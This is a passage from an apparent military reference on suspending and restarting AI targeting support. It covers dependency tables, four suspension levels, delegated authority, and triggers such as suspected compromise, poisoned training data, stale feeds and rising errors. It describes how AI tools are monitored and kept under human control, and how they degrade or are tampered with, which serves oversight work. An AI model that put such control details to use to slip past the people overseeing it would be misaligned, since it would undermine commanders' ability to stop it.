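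Last, the staff names the fallback for each function, in more detail than "manual search". The entry should list the posts and shifts that would do the work, the equipment and data they need, how much of the normal load they can handle, and when they last practised. It should confirm that the fallback does not share the fault, as a second vision model reading the same corrupted feed would. The finished entry can go into the unit's PACE plan, which names a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of doing a task.

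### *The AI Resilience Gap*

The most useful published method for finding out what depends on an AI system comes from finance. Shelby (2026) wrote *The AI Resilience Gap* for regulated firms in Britain and the European Union, mainly banks and other financial companies, which must show that their important services can continue through severe disruption. Shelby's central point is that a firm can have an accurate, fair, well-documented AI system and still be unable to operate if its supplier fails.

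The method has five steps:

1. Map every AI component to the services that rely on it.
2. Classify each one by how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it.
3. Extend the limit on tolerable disruption, which firms usually express as a length of time, so that it covers wrong answers as well as outages.
4. Provide a fallback and practise it.
5. Look across all services for suppliers on which too many of them depend.

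For the second step, Shelby uses three classes. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider in an acceptable time, "degradable" if the service could fall back to a reduced or manual method, and "irreducible" if it has no workable fallback. Combining these classes with criticality gives four tiers. Tier 1, which Shelby calls "the danger zone", contains critical components with no fallback. Tier 2 components are critical but have a fallback or substitute, which the firm should rehearse. Tier 3 components have no fallback but are not yet critical, so the main danger is that people gradually start using them for something important. Tier 4 components are neither critical nor hard to replace, and need only routine monitoring.

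The third step deals with what Shelby calls silent degradation. A model that scores loan applications can answer every request on time while its scores get steadily worse for a new group of customers. A monitor that checks only for outages will miss the decline. The detector in the snow has the same problem.

Shelby's strongest claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People count as a fallback only if enough of them are on duty, they can still do the job without the AI, and they practise it. Suppose a company puts a chatbot in front of its call centre. As long as the call centre can take all the calls, the chatbot belongs in Tier 2. If managers cut the call centre because the chatbot works well, the chatbot moves towards Tier 1 even though the software hasn't changed. The same concern applies to XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting cell of about 20 people.

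Shelby illustrates this argument with invented cases, and there are no data on whether firms that follow the method recover faster. Still, it would be hard to argue that a procedure nobody can staff protects anyone.

Silent degradation and the need for a staffed fallback apply to a military headquarters in almost the same way as to a firm. Other parts of the method need more adaptation because a commander, unlike a firm, cannot keep the same limit on disruption for a year. Six hours without a detector may be harmless in a quiet week but disastrous on the first day of a campaign, so a unit should rate its functions separately for each phase of the operation.

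An enemy can also choose when a system fails. A military fallback therefore has to survive the attack that made it necessary, whereas a firm whose chatbot breaks down can usually still use its call centre. An enemy may even want a unit to suspend its AI. If a unit is known to stop using its detector whenever false alarms rise, a few cheap decoys could slow it down just before an assault. Shelby's method focuses on a firm's dependence on AI and leaves attacks on AI-dependent services largely to future work.

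AI models are also much harder to substitute on a classified network. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI and could not easily start using other models. A unit mid-operation should treat a model as substitutable only if a replacement is already installed and the unit's analysts have used it.

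### Four levels of suspension

Once the map is finished, a commander can stop the faulty part and keep the rest running. The four levels below are this reference's own and do not come from doctrine.

At level 1 the AI keeps running, but nobody may act on its output until a person has confirmed it independently. An analyst could confirm a launcher by finding it in a radar image that the model never used, but not by looking again at the same picture with the yellow box still on it. The staff keeps every lead the AI produces, but checking them takes time. If each check takes ten minutes, four analysts need an hour and 40 minutes to get through the 40 doubtful targets from the snow case. This level works against false alarms but does little about launchers that the model missed.

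Level 2 turns off one function, such as vehicle detection in the snowy sector. The map, messages and other AI functions keep running, while people search by eye and cover much less ground. CSIS lists computer-vision detections, target management and generative AI as separate capabilities of Maven, which suggests, but does not prove, that a headquarters could turn off one of them alone. If the software does not allow this, the commander can order the staff to hide the detections and ignore them. This is a weaker measure because the software may still use the detections in its ranking and summaries.

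When the fault is in a model that does several jobs, level 3 stops that model, or everything from one supplier, wherever it is used. Maven's language models answer questions, help with courses of action, and support a library of rules on what the United States may share with its allies. Users can also build their own functions on them. If all of these used the same model, they would stop together, including any that nobody had listed. The map would keep working, as would vision models from other suppliers. If the supplier of the faulty model also runs the platform, level 3 may in practice shut everything off.

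A supplier can also force this level on a unit. In October 2026 Ukraine reported new restrictions on Starshield, a military satellite service that uses SpaceX's Starlink network. Its terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered interceptor drones. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that Palantir then sought to reassure Europeans that NATO's version of Maven has no "kill switch". Palantir has an obvious interest in giving that assurance. Even if it is true, software can also become unusable because nobody repairs or updates it. A dependency map should therefore record how long each function would last without its supplier's help.

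Level 4 shuts off the whole platform. This is the right response when an intruder may be able to alter anything on it, since the map and the target list are as doubtful as the detections. The unit keeps only what runs elsewhere, such as radios, printed lists and any older system it has maintained. It may also lose its usual means of telling everyone about the suspension, so the order has to go out through a channel outside the platform.

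### The launcher example on one page

The table below applies the procedure to the missile launcher at the edge of the wood. The targeting cell is imaginary and has 20 people in two shifts, with four analysts on each shift. The ratings are judgements for a busy day, and a real unit would make its own.

| Function | What feeds it | Who or what uses the output | Harm if wrong | Harm if absent | Fallback |
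|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting where to look | Earlier detections | Staff who direct the sensors | Medium: sensors watch an empty wood | Low for a day | Intelligence officer chooses areas from terrain and enemy habits |
| Detecting vehicles | Satellite and drone images | Analysts, ranking, summaries | High: a launcher goes unseen, or a lorry becomes a target | High within an hour | Three analysts search the priority areas; nobody searches the rest |
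| Ranking targets | Detections, target data | Analysts, targeting officer | Medium: the launcher waits behind a radar | Medium if the list is long | Targeting officer sorts by the commander's written priorities |
| Summarising reports | Intelligence reports | Analysts, lawyer, commander | High: the clinic drops out of the file | Medium after a few hours | Two analysts read the reports on the most urgent targets |
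| Proposing strike options | Position, fuel and weapons of friendly forces | Commander | Medium: a slow or unsuitable weapon | Low for ten targets, high for hundreds | Fires officer matches weapons to targets from status reports |
| Updating the list after a strike | New images, damage reports | Next day's target list | High: a surviving launcher leaves the list | Medium by the next day | One analyst compares images from before and after |
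| Shared map and lists (no AI needed) | The platform and its network | Everyone | High: friendly troops appear in the wrong place | High at once | Paper map, radio, lists printed every four hours |

Every row has a fallback, but the cell cannot use all of them at once. Manual detection takes three analysts, reading reports takes two, and comparing images for damage takes one, which makes six on a shift that has four. The cell can cover the loss of any one function, but losing the detector and the summariser together would leave it one analyst short. Checking each row separately would miss this shortfall, so a unit should add up the people in the last column for every combination of losses it thinks likely.

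The detector falls into two of Shelby's tiers. It is in Tier 2 for the priority areas, because three analysts can search them, and in Tier 1 for the rest of the theatre, because the cell could not realistically find enough people to search it. The commander should know before the operation that suspending the detector means giving up most of the wide search.

The fires officer needs current status reports to match weapons to targets by hand. If those reports travel through the platform, as the Marine Corps' now do, this fallback works at levels 2 and 3 but fails at level 4. The table lists the lawyer only as a user of the summaries, so anyone who suspends the summariser has to tell the lawyer, and should say which files it has already processed.

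A table drawn up without testing will contain mistakes. The easiest way to find them is to turn off one function for an hour during an exercise and record everything else that stops or goes wrong. Shelby recommends exercising fallbacks for much the same reason, and treats a fallback that exists only on paper as a serious finding. The unit should repeat the test after any major software update and whenever it takes over another unit's tools.

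## Deciding who may suspend and who may restart

Once a headquarters has listed its AI functions and knows what it would lose without each one, it must decide who may order a suspension. The law leaves this choice almost entirely to the armed forces. The plausible candidates are the operator, the chief of the staff cell, the unit commander, higher headquarters, a technical or responsible-AI officer, the legal adviser and the supplier.

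### Seven candidates

The operator usually notices a fault first. In the imaginary targeting cell, the analyst finds yellow boxes around snow-covered rocks and could stop using them within seconds. But one analyst sees only part of the output and can't easily tell a failing model from a brief run of errors. Analysts answer for their own judgements rather than for the mission, so they may underestimate how much a suspension disrupts everyone else's work. Some might stop a tool because checking it is tedious. CSET recommends thorough training for operators, with a qualifying examination for those involved in lethal operations. A unit that follows this advice can more safely let its operators suspend a tool.

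The cell chief is the best judge of whether the detector itself has gone wrong, because the chief can compare the rejections of all four analysts on shift. The chief can also act within a few minutes. But the chief answers for how many targets the cell produces, and may keep a doubtful detector running because the cell promised 40 by morning.

The unit commander knows how much capability the mission can lose and still succeed. Only the commander can properly decide to give up most of the wide search for launchers on a night when launchers are the main threat, because the commander answers for the result whatever the software did. However, commanders depend on what their staff tells them, and they may be asleep, travelling or in a meeting, so a decision may take 15 minutes or more. A commander could also misuse the power, either by refusing a suspension to keep up the pace of strikes or by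 ordering one to avoid having a ranking on record that contradicts a favoured plan.

Higher headquarters can see whether several brigades have reported the same fault, which no single brigade can. It is also responsible for the operational picture they share. But it is slow to understand local problems, and it may use its authority to suspend AI tools as a way to control its subordinates' work. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that an apparently "omniscient operational picture" may tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical action.

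A technical officer can check the logs for a recent update. CSET proposes a similar post, a responsible-AI officer in each unit, modelled on the services' existing safety and mishap programs. This officer would pass on new information, teach colleagues about AI, document flaws and user mistakes, report incidents to a higher authority and help reduce risks. CSET does not list ordering a suspension among these duties. The omission makes some sense, because the officer does not answer for the mission and could insist on laboratory standards for a detector during an attack. An officer whose job is to promote AI might also be slow to stop it. But an officer who can only report a fault may be unable to stop the staff from acting on bad output. A good compromise is to let this officer require independent confirmation of the output, and to require the officer's advice before anyone restarts the function.

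The legal adviser sees the file on a target shortly before the strike and can object at once. The adviser is responsible for the legal advice and usually cannot see the detector's error rate. With a general power to suspend, an adviser could block an operation for reasons that have little to do with software. A narrower right to require that someone confirm the AI's contribution to any file under review would suit the job better.

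The supplier should have a duty to warn the unit but no authority to suspend anything. It may know the model best and may have seen the same fault at another customer, though on a classified network it may see nothing. It is accountable to its owners and bound by its contract, and if it could stop a model in wartime, it could use that right to bargain over price or policy.

### Central or delegated authority

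The best argument for central control is that one unit's decision to suspend can mislead its neighbours. Suppose two brigades share a map, and one of them stops using the vehicle detector in its sector because of the snow. The detector's yellow boxes disappear from that part of the map. Officers in the other brigade may assume the area has no launchers and send a convoy past it. A headquarters above both brigades could warn the second one or arrange for a drone to cover the gap. It could also prevent one nervous cell from switching off a service that a whole division relies on.

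Delegation is faster, and it fits the way most Western armies say they command. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to robots and other AI-enabled systems. They argue that control through continuous intervention is vulnerable because an enemy can interfere with the network links, while delegated authority lets the force keep acting within the commander's intent. They are writing about machines that act on their own, but the point about links applies equally to a unit that must ask permission to suspend its AI decision support.

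An armed force could move suspension authority between levels of command as the situation changes. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes commanders temporarily taking back control, for instance to coordinate a complex operation, and handing it down again as circumstances change. Similarly, a division might hold suspension authority on the first night of a campaign, when every unit works from one target list, and pass it to the brigades when they disperse. An analyst on duty at three in the morning has to know who holds the authority, so the order should tie each change to a phase of the operation that everybody will recognise.

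Much of the conflict goes away if the order has separate rules for using the detector's output and for producing it. Any unit should be able to stop relying on the detector for its own decisions, but only the headquarters that runs it should be able to switch it off for everyone. This rule still leaves the convoy in danger, because nobody can tell a sector that analysts have cleared from one that nobody has looked at. A unit that stops searching with the detector must therefore also mark its sector as "not searched" on the shared map.

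### What it costs to ask first

Suppose the chief of the cell has to ask brigade for permission to stop using the detector, brigade has to ask division, and each level takes 15 minutes. If the detector makes 40 recommendations an hour, another 20 arrive before the cell gets permission. The delay would occur even if nobody was slow, since 15 minutes to find the right officer, explain the problem and get a decision would be quite good in the middle of a battle.

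Those 20 recommendations are in addition to the ones that arrived before anyone noticed the problem. If the snow began two hours before the first complaint, the detector has already made 80 recommendations in bad conditions, and some are now on target lists. Faster approval doesn't address those 80, so the staff has to trace them separately.

Asking first also prevents some needless suspensions, because some alarms are false. Suppose that analysts raise three alarms and only one is right, and that a failing detector gets half its recommendations wrong while a healthy one gets them all right, which is optimistic. If 20 recommendations arrive during each half-hour wait, 10 of the 60 will be wrong. Stopping at once on every alarm would block those 10 but also delay 50 good ones. Delaying five good leads for each error avoided is probably acceptable when the targets are warehouses, but it may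 be a terrible trade when they are launchers about to fire.

A unit can avoid most of this dilemma by using the mildest level of suspension as a holding measure. The analyst's alarm puts the detector on level 1 immediately, so nobody acts on its output without independent confirmation while the request for anything stronger goes up the chain. If each check takes ten minutes, four analysts doing nothing else can check 12 of the 20 recommendations in the half hour, and the other eight wait. If the alarm turns out to be false, the unit has lost some speed for 30 minutes, which is a small enough loss to let any analyst order level 1.

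### Many may stop, few may restart

Firing ranges and flying units have long handled a similar problem by letting many people stop an activity and very few restart it. West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief* states that anyone who sees an unsafe act can call a cease-fire. The U.S. Army's *Fort Knox Range Regulation* (2025) also requires a safety officer who has no other duties during the training and must order an immediate cease-fire when any unsafe condition appears. Only the officer in charge may ask to resume live firing, and the installation's range operations desk must agree.

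The asymmetry makes sense because a careless restart can kill somebody, while a needless cease-fire wastes only a few minutes. The two decisions also require different knowledge. A single soldier can see a person walking in front of the guns but may not know whether everyone else is clear.

Aircrews use two calls that differ in how much they stop. Under the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of air training rules, "knock it off" ends the whole scenario, for reasons such as a dangerous situation, a malfunction that affects flight safety or a crew losing track of what is happening around it. "Terminate" stops one aircraft's manoeuvres or one part of a larger exercise when safety is not at stake. According to *Air Force T-38 Track Intermediates*, a training text, any member of a flight may make the knock-it-off call. Every aircraft then acknowledges it by call sign, as in a roll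 call, and the crews need verbal clearance from the flight lead, the mission commander or the exercise director before they resume. A headquarters should copy the roll call rather than rely on an e-mail to all staff, because a missing reply immediately shows who may have missed the message.

*Standard Phraseology*, an information sheet for US Navy gunnery officers, describes two orders that stop the guns while the crew keeps tracking the target. After "cease fire" the crew drops the firing solution, the calculation that aims the gun, but after "check fire" it keeps the solution and stays ready to shoot. A suspended detector could similarly keep running, with its output visible only to the technical officer. The officer could then compare its marks with what analysts find by eye, which would provide some evidence for deciding whether to restart it.

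The sources differ on who should order a restart. The gunnery sheet lets anyone who recognises a danger order "silence", which makes everyone freeze, but only the on-site supervisor may order "carry on". In SIMCT's *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, a manual for a naval gunfire simulator, the person who stopped the firing must be the one to cancel the order. The simulator's rule prevents others from dismissing the original concern. But it works badly in a headquarters, where the analyst who raised the alarm may have gone off shift, and it lets one stubborn person keep a function off indefinitely. The supervisor's rule is better for staff work, provided that whoever restarts the function first hears from the person who stopped it or reads that person's note.

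### Where the comparison with a range breaks down

These rules come mainly from training, where everyone wants the stop to work. When a pilot calls "knock it off", the pilots playing the enemy stop as well. The Air Force manual forbids anyone practising deceptive radio transmissions from faking the call. A real enemy would have reason to fake the call or to provoke a suspension with decoys. This is the main reason to limit the universal right to suspend to level 1, which slows a unit down but does not blind it.

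A cease-fire also makes a range safe, whereas a headquarters that stops its detector still faces a launcher at the edge of the wood that can fire. The night-vision rule in the Air Force manual is a closer parallel. If any part of a crew's night-vision devices fails, the crew must switch to instruments immediately and may use the devices again only after correcting the fault. The aircraft can keep flying throughout because the manual also requires every flight, except those by helicopters, to plan a back-up option without the devices.

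Danger on a firing range is also usually visible. Anyone can recognise a person in front of a gun, but an analyst who suspects that a model has deteriorated may have only five odd results in a row as evidence. False alarms will therefore be more common in a headquarters than on a range, and each will be more disruptive. After a cease-fire, no rounds remain in the chamber once the crews have cleared their weapons, but a detector's earlier mistakes stay in target lists and summaries after it stops.

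On a range, it hardly matters if the officer in charge takes an hour to restart the system, but in combat, analysts who lose the detector until noon after raising an alarm at midnight will learn not to raise alarms. Restart authority should therefore belong to few people, but they must be close at hand, generally no more than one level above whoever ordered the suspension, and they must have a deadline for deciding.

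### Lost communications and disagreement

At Fort Knox, an officer in charge who loses contact with range operations must stop firing until contact is restored. That rule is right for a range, but if a unit at war had to suspend its AI whenever it lost contact, an enemy could turn the AI off with a jammer. When a field unit loses contact with whoever holds an authority, that authority should instead pass to the next post on a written list, which should always include someone within the unit.

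A unit that loses its links also stops receiving warnings. If a brigade loses its link at eleven and division discovers at noon that someone has tampered with a model, the brigade will not know to stop using it. After a fixed period without contact, perhaps four hours, the brigade could switch to level 1 for any model that division monitors on its behalf. This keeps the caution of the range rule but limits the disruption to what a fighting unit can tolerate. A suspension that reaches its time limit while the link is down should stay in force until the successor reviews it. Otherwise a faulty detector would come back into use because a radio had failed.

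If the chief of the cell wants to suspend the detector, the commander may refuse, having accepted the risk to the mission, but should record the decision and the reason for it. The chief should then be free to report the fault to the technical officer at the next level up, and no analyst should have to certify a detection they do not believe. If the commander suspends the detector and an analyst thinks it is working well, the analyst must comply but can ask for an early review. The worst choice is to use the output privately in the meantime, because colleagues will assume that a lead from that desk came from a human search.

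### A partner's output keeps arriving

The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, illustrates the coalition problem with a short scene. An Australian commander receives a target recommendation from a partner nation's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. A partner intelligence cell has spent 16 hours establishing the target's pattern of life, but the commander has met none of its members. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 for the legal officer. The commander asks whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. No written procedure covers this, so the commander improvises one. The strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck.

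The commander in this scene cannot suspend the partner's model, which belongs to another country and will keep sending recommendations whatever the Australians decide. The senior Australian officer can only order Australian forces not to act on them. For that order to work, each recommendation needs a label showing its origin, and the label has to stay attached when staff copy the target onto a joint list. It is easiest to send everything from the partner's model to a separate queue, where someone confirms it before it goes any further.

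Two of The Cove's proposals would help here, though neither is a suspension. Staff would flag a recommendation if it came from a partner, if the model's training data were of unknown origin, or if the model had recently been updated. A flagged strike could still go ahead, with fuller records and a review afterwards, but above a set threshold a second person would have to approve it. The article also gives the legal officer five questions to ask. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence held independently of the AI, which amounts to level 1 for a single target.

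Independent confirmation takes ten minutes, so a commander who insists on it at 02:47, with only 90 seconds available, has in practice refused the strike. That may well be the right decision. But the commander should know before the shift starts whether the partner's output needs confirmation, so that analysts can begin checking during the 16 hours when the file is growing.

The Australians must also tell their partner when they stop using their own detector. Its earlier marks may already be on the partner's target list, and the partner may be counting on the detector to watch a shared border. The liaison officer should hear about the suspension as soon as the neighbouring brigade does.

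### A supplier who can change the model

A model can change or stop without an order from anybody in the chain of command. How likely this is depends on where the model runs. A supplier that hosts it can replace it overnight, while a supplier whose model sits on a closed military network may have no access to it. A unit should know which arrangement it has. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed and no visibility into them. The company made this argument in a dispute over its exclusion from military contracts, and the court upheld the exclusion in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

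The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that, before deploying critical systems, the government should ensure it keeps the contractual and technical authority to stop the model, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and continue essential work if the relationship with the vendor fails. This proposal is sound but incomplete. Freezing a version especially helps analysts who have spent months learning its weaknesses, but it also leaves any security hole in that version open, so somebody has to decide how long to wait for a repair.

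A headquarters in the field cannot renegotiate the contract, but it can write two rules. The first is that an unannounced change to a model puts the model's output on level 1 until the technical officer has looked at it. The second is that a supplier that learns of a fault calls a named duty officer, who decides what to do. If the supplier cuts off the service instead, nobody has to decide whether to suspend it, and the unit goes to its fallback.

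### Building human choices into the software

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that halting the software is the wrong way to keep people in control. They accept that a human who approves only the final strike comes in too late, but they think stopping for human approval at every step would lose the speed that makes AI worth having. Instead, they want programmers to build the commander's intent into the system in advance.

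Their model treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum, written A(ƒ). Low frequencies stand for what changes slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(ƒ), sets the strength of each part of the spectrum, and S(ƒ) is the resulting behaviour. In the case of the launcher, a ban on nominating targets close to a clinic would hold all day, while the software's ranking of launchers could change every minute.

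The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* is blunter, placing control mainly "at the moment of design" and questioning the assumption that one person deciding in the moment embodies the right priorities better than a system built on doctrine, rules of engagement and ethical limits.

A unit should build in every limit it can. A limit written calmly in advance applies without delay to all 40 recommendations in an hour, and a tired officer at 02:47 may well judge worse than the people who wrote it. But such limits rely on the same data as the rest of the system. A ban on targets near clinics does not protect a clinic that is missing from the database, and a statement of the commander's intent does not help a detector recognise launchers under snow. Suspension is mostly for dangers that nobody foresaw when the limits were written.

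The Modern War Institute article also argues that real-time human oversight cannot reliably make up for a poorly constructed system. If that is right, it is a reason to be able to stop the function that produces bad recommendations rather than rely on catching them one at a time.

Annett and Giordano still want people to be able to intervene. *Losing the Loop* (2026) describes the same model with compulsory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, outputs that people can inspect, and logs that they can audit. It defines meaningful involvement partly as a sustained ability to challenge or override what the system produces. Somebody must still hold the right to override it, and naming that person before the operation is one of the human choices that Annett and Giordano want to settle early.

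### A sample delegation

The table below assigns the authority for the imaginary targeting cell and the brigade above it. The times are examples, and a unit should set its own after an exercise. When a time limit runs out, the person with restart authority must renew the suspension or end it, and AI support stays suspended unless they end it.

| Suspension | Who may order it | Time limit | Who must hear of it | Who may restart |
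|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: confirm output independently | Any operator; the technical officer; the legal adviser for files under review | 30 minutes | Everyone in the cell, at once | Chief of the cell |
| Level 2: one function off | Chief of the cell | 4 hours | Commander and neighbouring units, within 10 minutes | Commander |
| Level 3: one model or supplier off | Commander | 12 hours | Higher headquarters, neighbours and coalition liaison officers, within 15 minutes | Commander, or higher headquarters if other units have the same fault |
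| Level 4: whole platform off | Commander; the technical officer if an intruder may control it | 12 hours | Everyone, by a channel outside the platform | Higher headquarters |
| Partner's output: own forces stop acting on it | Senior national officer | 12 hours | Partner's liaison officer and own units, within 15 minutes | Senior national officer |

Anyone higher in the chain may order whatever a subordinate may order. The supplier holds no authority, so it does not appear in the table. Before each restart at level 2 or above, the technical officer gives advice and the function must pass its restart tests.

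The commander then signs a written order that covers the following items, shown here for the vehicle detector:

- Scope: vehicle detection from satellite and drone images in the brigade's area. The order should also state whether a suspension covers marks that are already on target lists.
- Level: up to level 2 for the chief of the cell, with anything stronger reserved for the commander.
- Holder: the post and not the person, so that the authority does not go home at the end of a shift. Fort Knox makes its range officers' certification cards valid for a year and requires a fresh signature whenever the unit's commander changes. A delegation should lapse in the same way, since a new commander may not want to accept the old one's risks.
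- Successor: at least two further posts in order, with the length of silence after which each takes over. Ten minutes without an answer is reasonable for a level 2 decision.
- Duration: the time limit for each suspension, and the phase of the operation in which the delegation itself applies.
- Notification: who tells whom, by what means, and who calls the roll to find out which desks have not heard.
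- Protection from reprisal: a promise that nobody will suffer in an appraisal, a posting or a disciplinary case for a suspension ordered in good faith and within the order's limits, even if the alarm proves false.

A commander can promise not to punish a false alarm but cannot bind every officer who later sits on a promotion board, so the order should require a short record of what the person saw at the time. A reviewer can then judge the decision on that evidence and not on how the battle turned out. Protection from punishment should not extend to someone who stops the detector to escape work or who hides the suspension from the next shift. It should also cover an officer who considers an alarm and keeps the detector running in good faith, because otherwise the safest choice for an officer's career will be to stop it whenever in doubt.

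## Setting the conditions for suspending and resuming

A cell chief with a signed delegation still has to decide when to use it. That decision is easier with triggers, which are observable conditions, agreed in advance, that require or permit a suspension. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare such criteria to weapons postures, which restrict or expand what operators may do with a weapon as the situation changes. They want commanders to adjust or end the use of AI decision support when conditions change enough to affect it, but leave the exact criteria to each commander.

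The criteria must state what a unit does when nobody knows how well the AI is working. The unit can keep using the AI until someone shows that it has gone wrong, which avoids needless suspensions but delays necessary ones. Or it can suspend the AI until someone shows that it works, which would keep good models switched off much of the time because staff can prove little from the few outputs they have checked. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) notes this problem in automated monitoring, where a cautious estimate can activate the fallback even though the true risk is acceptable.

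A unit can use both mandatory and discretionary triggers. Mandatory triggers suit situations where earlier evidence about the model no longer applies, so the model has to be tested again. Discretionary triggers suit situations where that evidence still applies but the results are getting worse.

### Mandatory triggers

*Policy Cards* (2025) describes rules for a hospital triage assistant. Managers compare its median handover time over 30 days with a 15-minute target, but if the software issues even one prescription on its own, the rollback plan takes effect. A headquarters needs a similar short list of events that require suspension, whatever the drawbacks.

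Suspected compromise belongs on the list because a tampered model can appear to work normally. The technical officer can look for unexplained logins and compare the model file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with that of the approved copy. The staff can also run a few images with known contents through the detector on every shift to see whether its answers have changed. These checks would probably miss false examples planted in the training data before delivery, an attack listed by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, because the file would match the approved copy. The unit therefore depends on warnings from the supplier or higher headquarters, and such a warning should be enough to require a suspension.

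A missing or stale data feed is the easiest condition to observe, since software can compare the time on each record with a limit. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes the Oralytics study, which used a preset decision whenever the algorithm failed to retrieve its data. Old data can be more dangerous than missing data because an old record can be mistaken for a current one.

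The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is a good argument for software that blocks stale records instead of just warning about them. American planners believed the site was a naval base. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence for "expediency". The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note was in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database.

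These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people and old data, and if they are right, switching off the AI would not have saved the school. The suspension trigger should therefore apply to target records as well as the model. Once a target's record passes its age limit, the software should not add the target to a strike list until an analyst has compared the record with a current image.

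A serious unexplained error is one that could have killed civilians or friendly troops if nobody had caught it, and whose cause the staff cannot find within, say, 30 minutes. There is usually an obvious reason why a timber lorry was marked as a launcher, but there may not be one for a friendly convoy marked as enemy armour. One such unexplained case is enough to suspend the system. Analysts and lawyers can find these errors, and they can also show up in damage reports. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a Red Cross (ICRC) report on military decision support, warns that machine learning can fail in ways that testing cannot anticipate, and that the errors can cascade through later functions.

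To recognise untested conditions, the staff needs a card listing the terrain, weather, sensors, target types and model version that the developers tested. Someone compares the card with the actual conditions at the start of each shift and whenever the weather changes. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) says that performance outside the training conditions degrades "unpredictably and without warning". According to Pentagon data cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026), Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, but less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, so they describe older models.

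Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models change constantly and that a single test before deployment soon goes out of date. The card therefore includes the model version, and each update needs a new card.

A change in conditions may not by itself justify suspending a function. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) argue in *Deciding When to Decide* that a detectable change is not in itself a reason to revise a decision. In their example, a city sets the boundary between two police districts, and then demand for police grows evenly on both sides. The data look different, but the old boundary is still the best one. They would act only when the current choice is worse than the best alternative by more than a set tolerance. This is sound advice when someone can estimate the difference, but nobody can on the first morning of snow, so the required response should be mild. The independent checks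 at level 1 also give the staff the evidence they need to make that estimate, and after enough checks snow becomes a tested condition.

### Discretionary triggers

A rising error rate is the most natural sign of trouble, but the staff can measure it only by checking a random sample of the detector's output. Conflict with other sources is easier to observe. If a patrol reports vehicles in a wood that the detector shows as empty, someone records the conflict, and a run of unresolved conflicts becomes a reason to act. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that uses disagreement in a similar way to detect deterioration before the right answers are known, and that is designed to avoid alarms about harmless changes.

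The volume of output is also worth watching because counting it requires no judgement. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared a warning model's output in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each hospital system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Total alerts rose by 43 per cent even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. A sudden jump like this is a good reason to begin checking, but it does not prove the alerts were wrong. The remaining patients may have been sicker, just as a detector may mark twice as many vehicles because the enemy has begun an attack.

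Operator doubt is harder to use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats spotting a failing system as a signal detection task, in which people pick out a real problem from background noise. Their interpretation depends partly on the consequences they expect from a mistake or an intervention. An analyst who expects blame for slowing the cell will need stronger evidence than a colleague who does not, and automation bias may keep some analysts from feeling doubt at all. The log should record what the analyst saw, and the chief should ask a second analyst for an opinion before mentioning the first one's concern. The model's confidence score is a poor substitute for either opinion. Livingstone describes an experimental Air Force targeting system that in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time but had a confidence score of 90 per cent.

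*Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends scaling the response to the problem. A breach of a limit restricts what the software may do, and a persistent breach triggers a more conservative method. The table applies this idea to the vehicle detector, using numbers that are starting points for an exercise.

| Trigger | What the staff observes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected compromise (mandatory) | Wrong checksum, unexplained login, new answer on a known image, outside warning | Level 1 at once, then level 3, or level 4 if an intruder may have reached the platform |
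| Lost or stale feed (mandatory) | No new image for two hours, or a target record past its age limit | Level 2 for functions using the feed; no strike on the old record |
| Serious unexplained error (mandatory) | One potentially lethal error with no cause found in 30 minutes | Level 1 at once, then level 2 |
| Untested conditions (mandatory) | Weather, terrain, sensor or model version missing from the card | Level 1 |
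| Rising error rate (discretionary) | Four errors in 20 random checks | Level 1 while the chief considers level 2 |
| Conflict with other sources (discretionary) | Three unresolved conflicts in a shift, or a sudden jump in output | Level 1 in the affected sector |
| Operator doubt (discretionary) | One analyst logs a concern | Level 1; the chief considers level 2 if a second analyst agrees |

### Comparing AI-assisted and manual work

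For a discretionary trigger, the chief has to judge whether the mission would do better by hand. The comparison needs four quantities. A is the net value per hour of the AI-assisted work, meaning the value of correct recommendations minus the harm from wrong ones. M is the same for manual work. T is the number of hours until the operation ends or the AI is likely to be working properly again, whichever comes first. K is the cost of the changeover, including lost time and confusion. Suspension is worthwhile when

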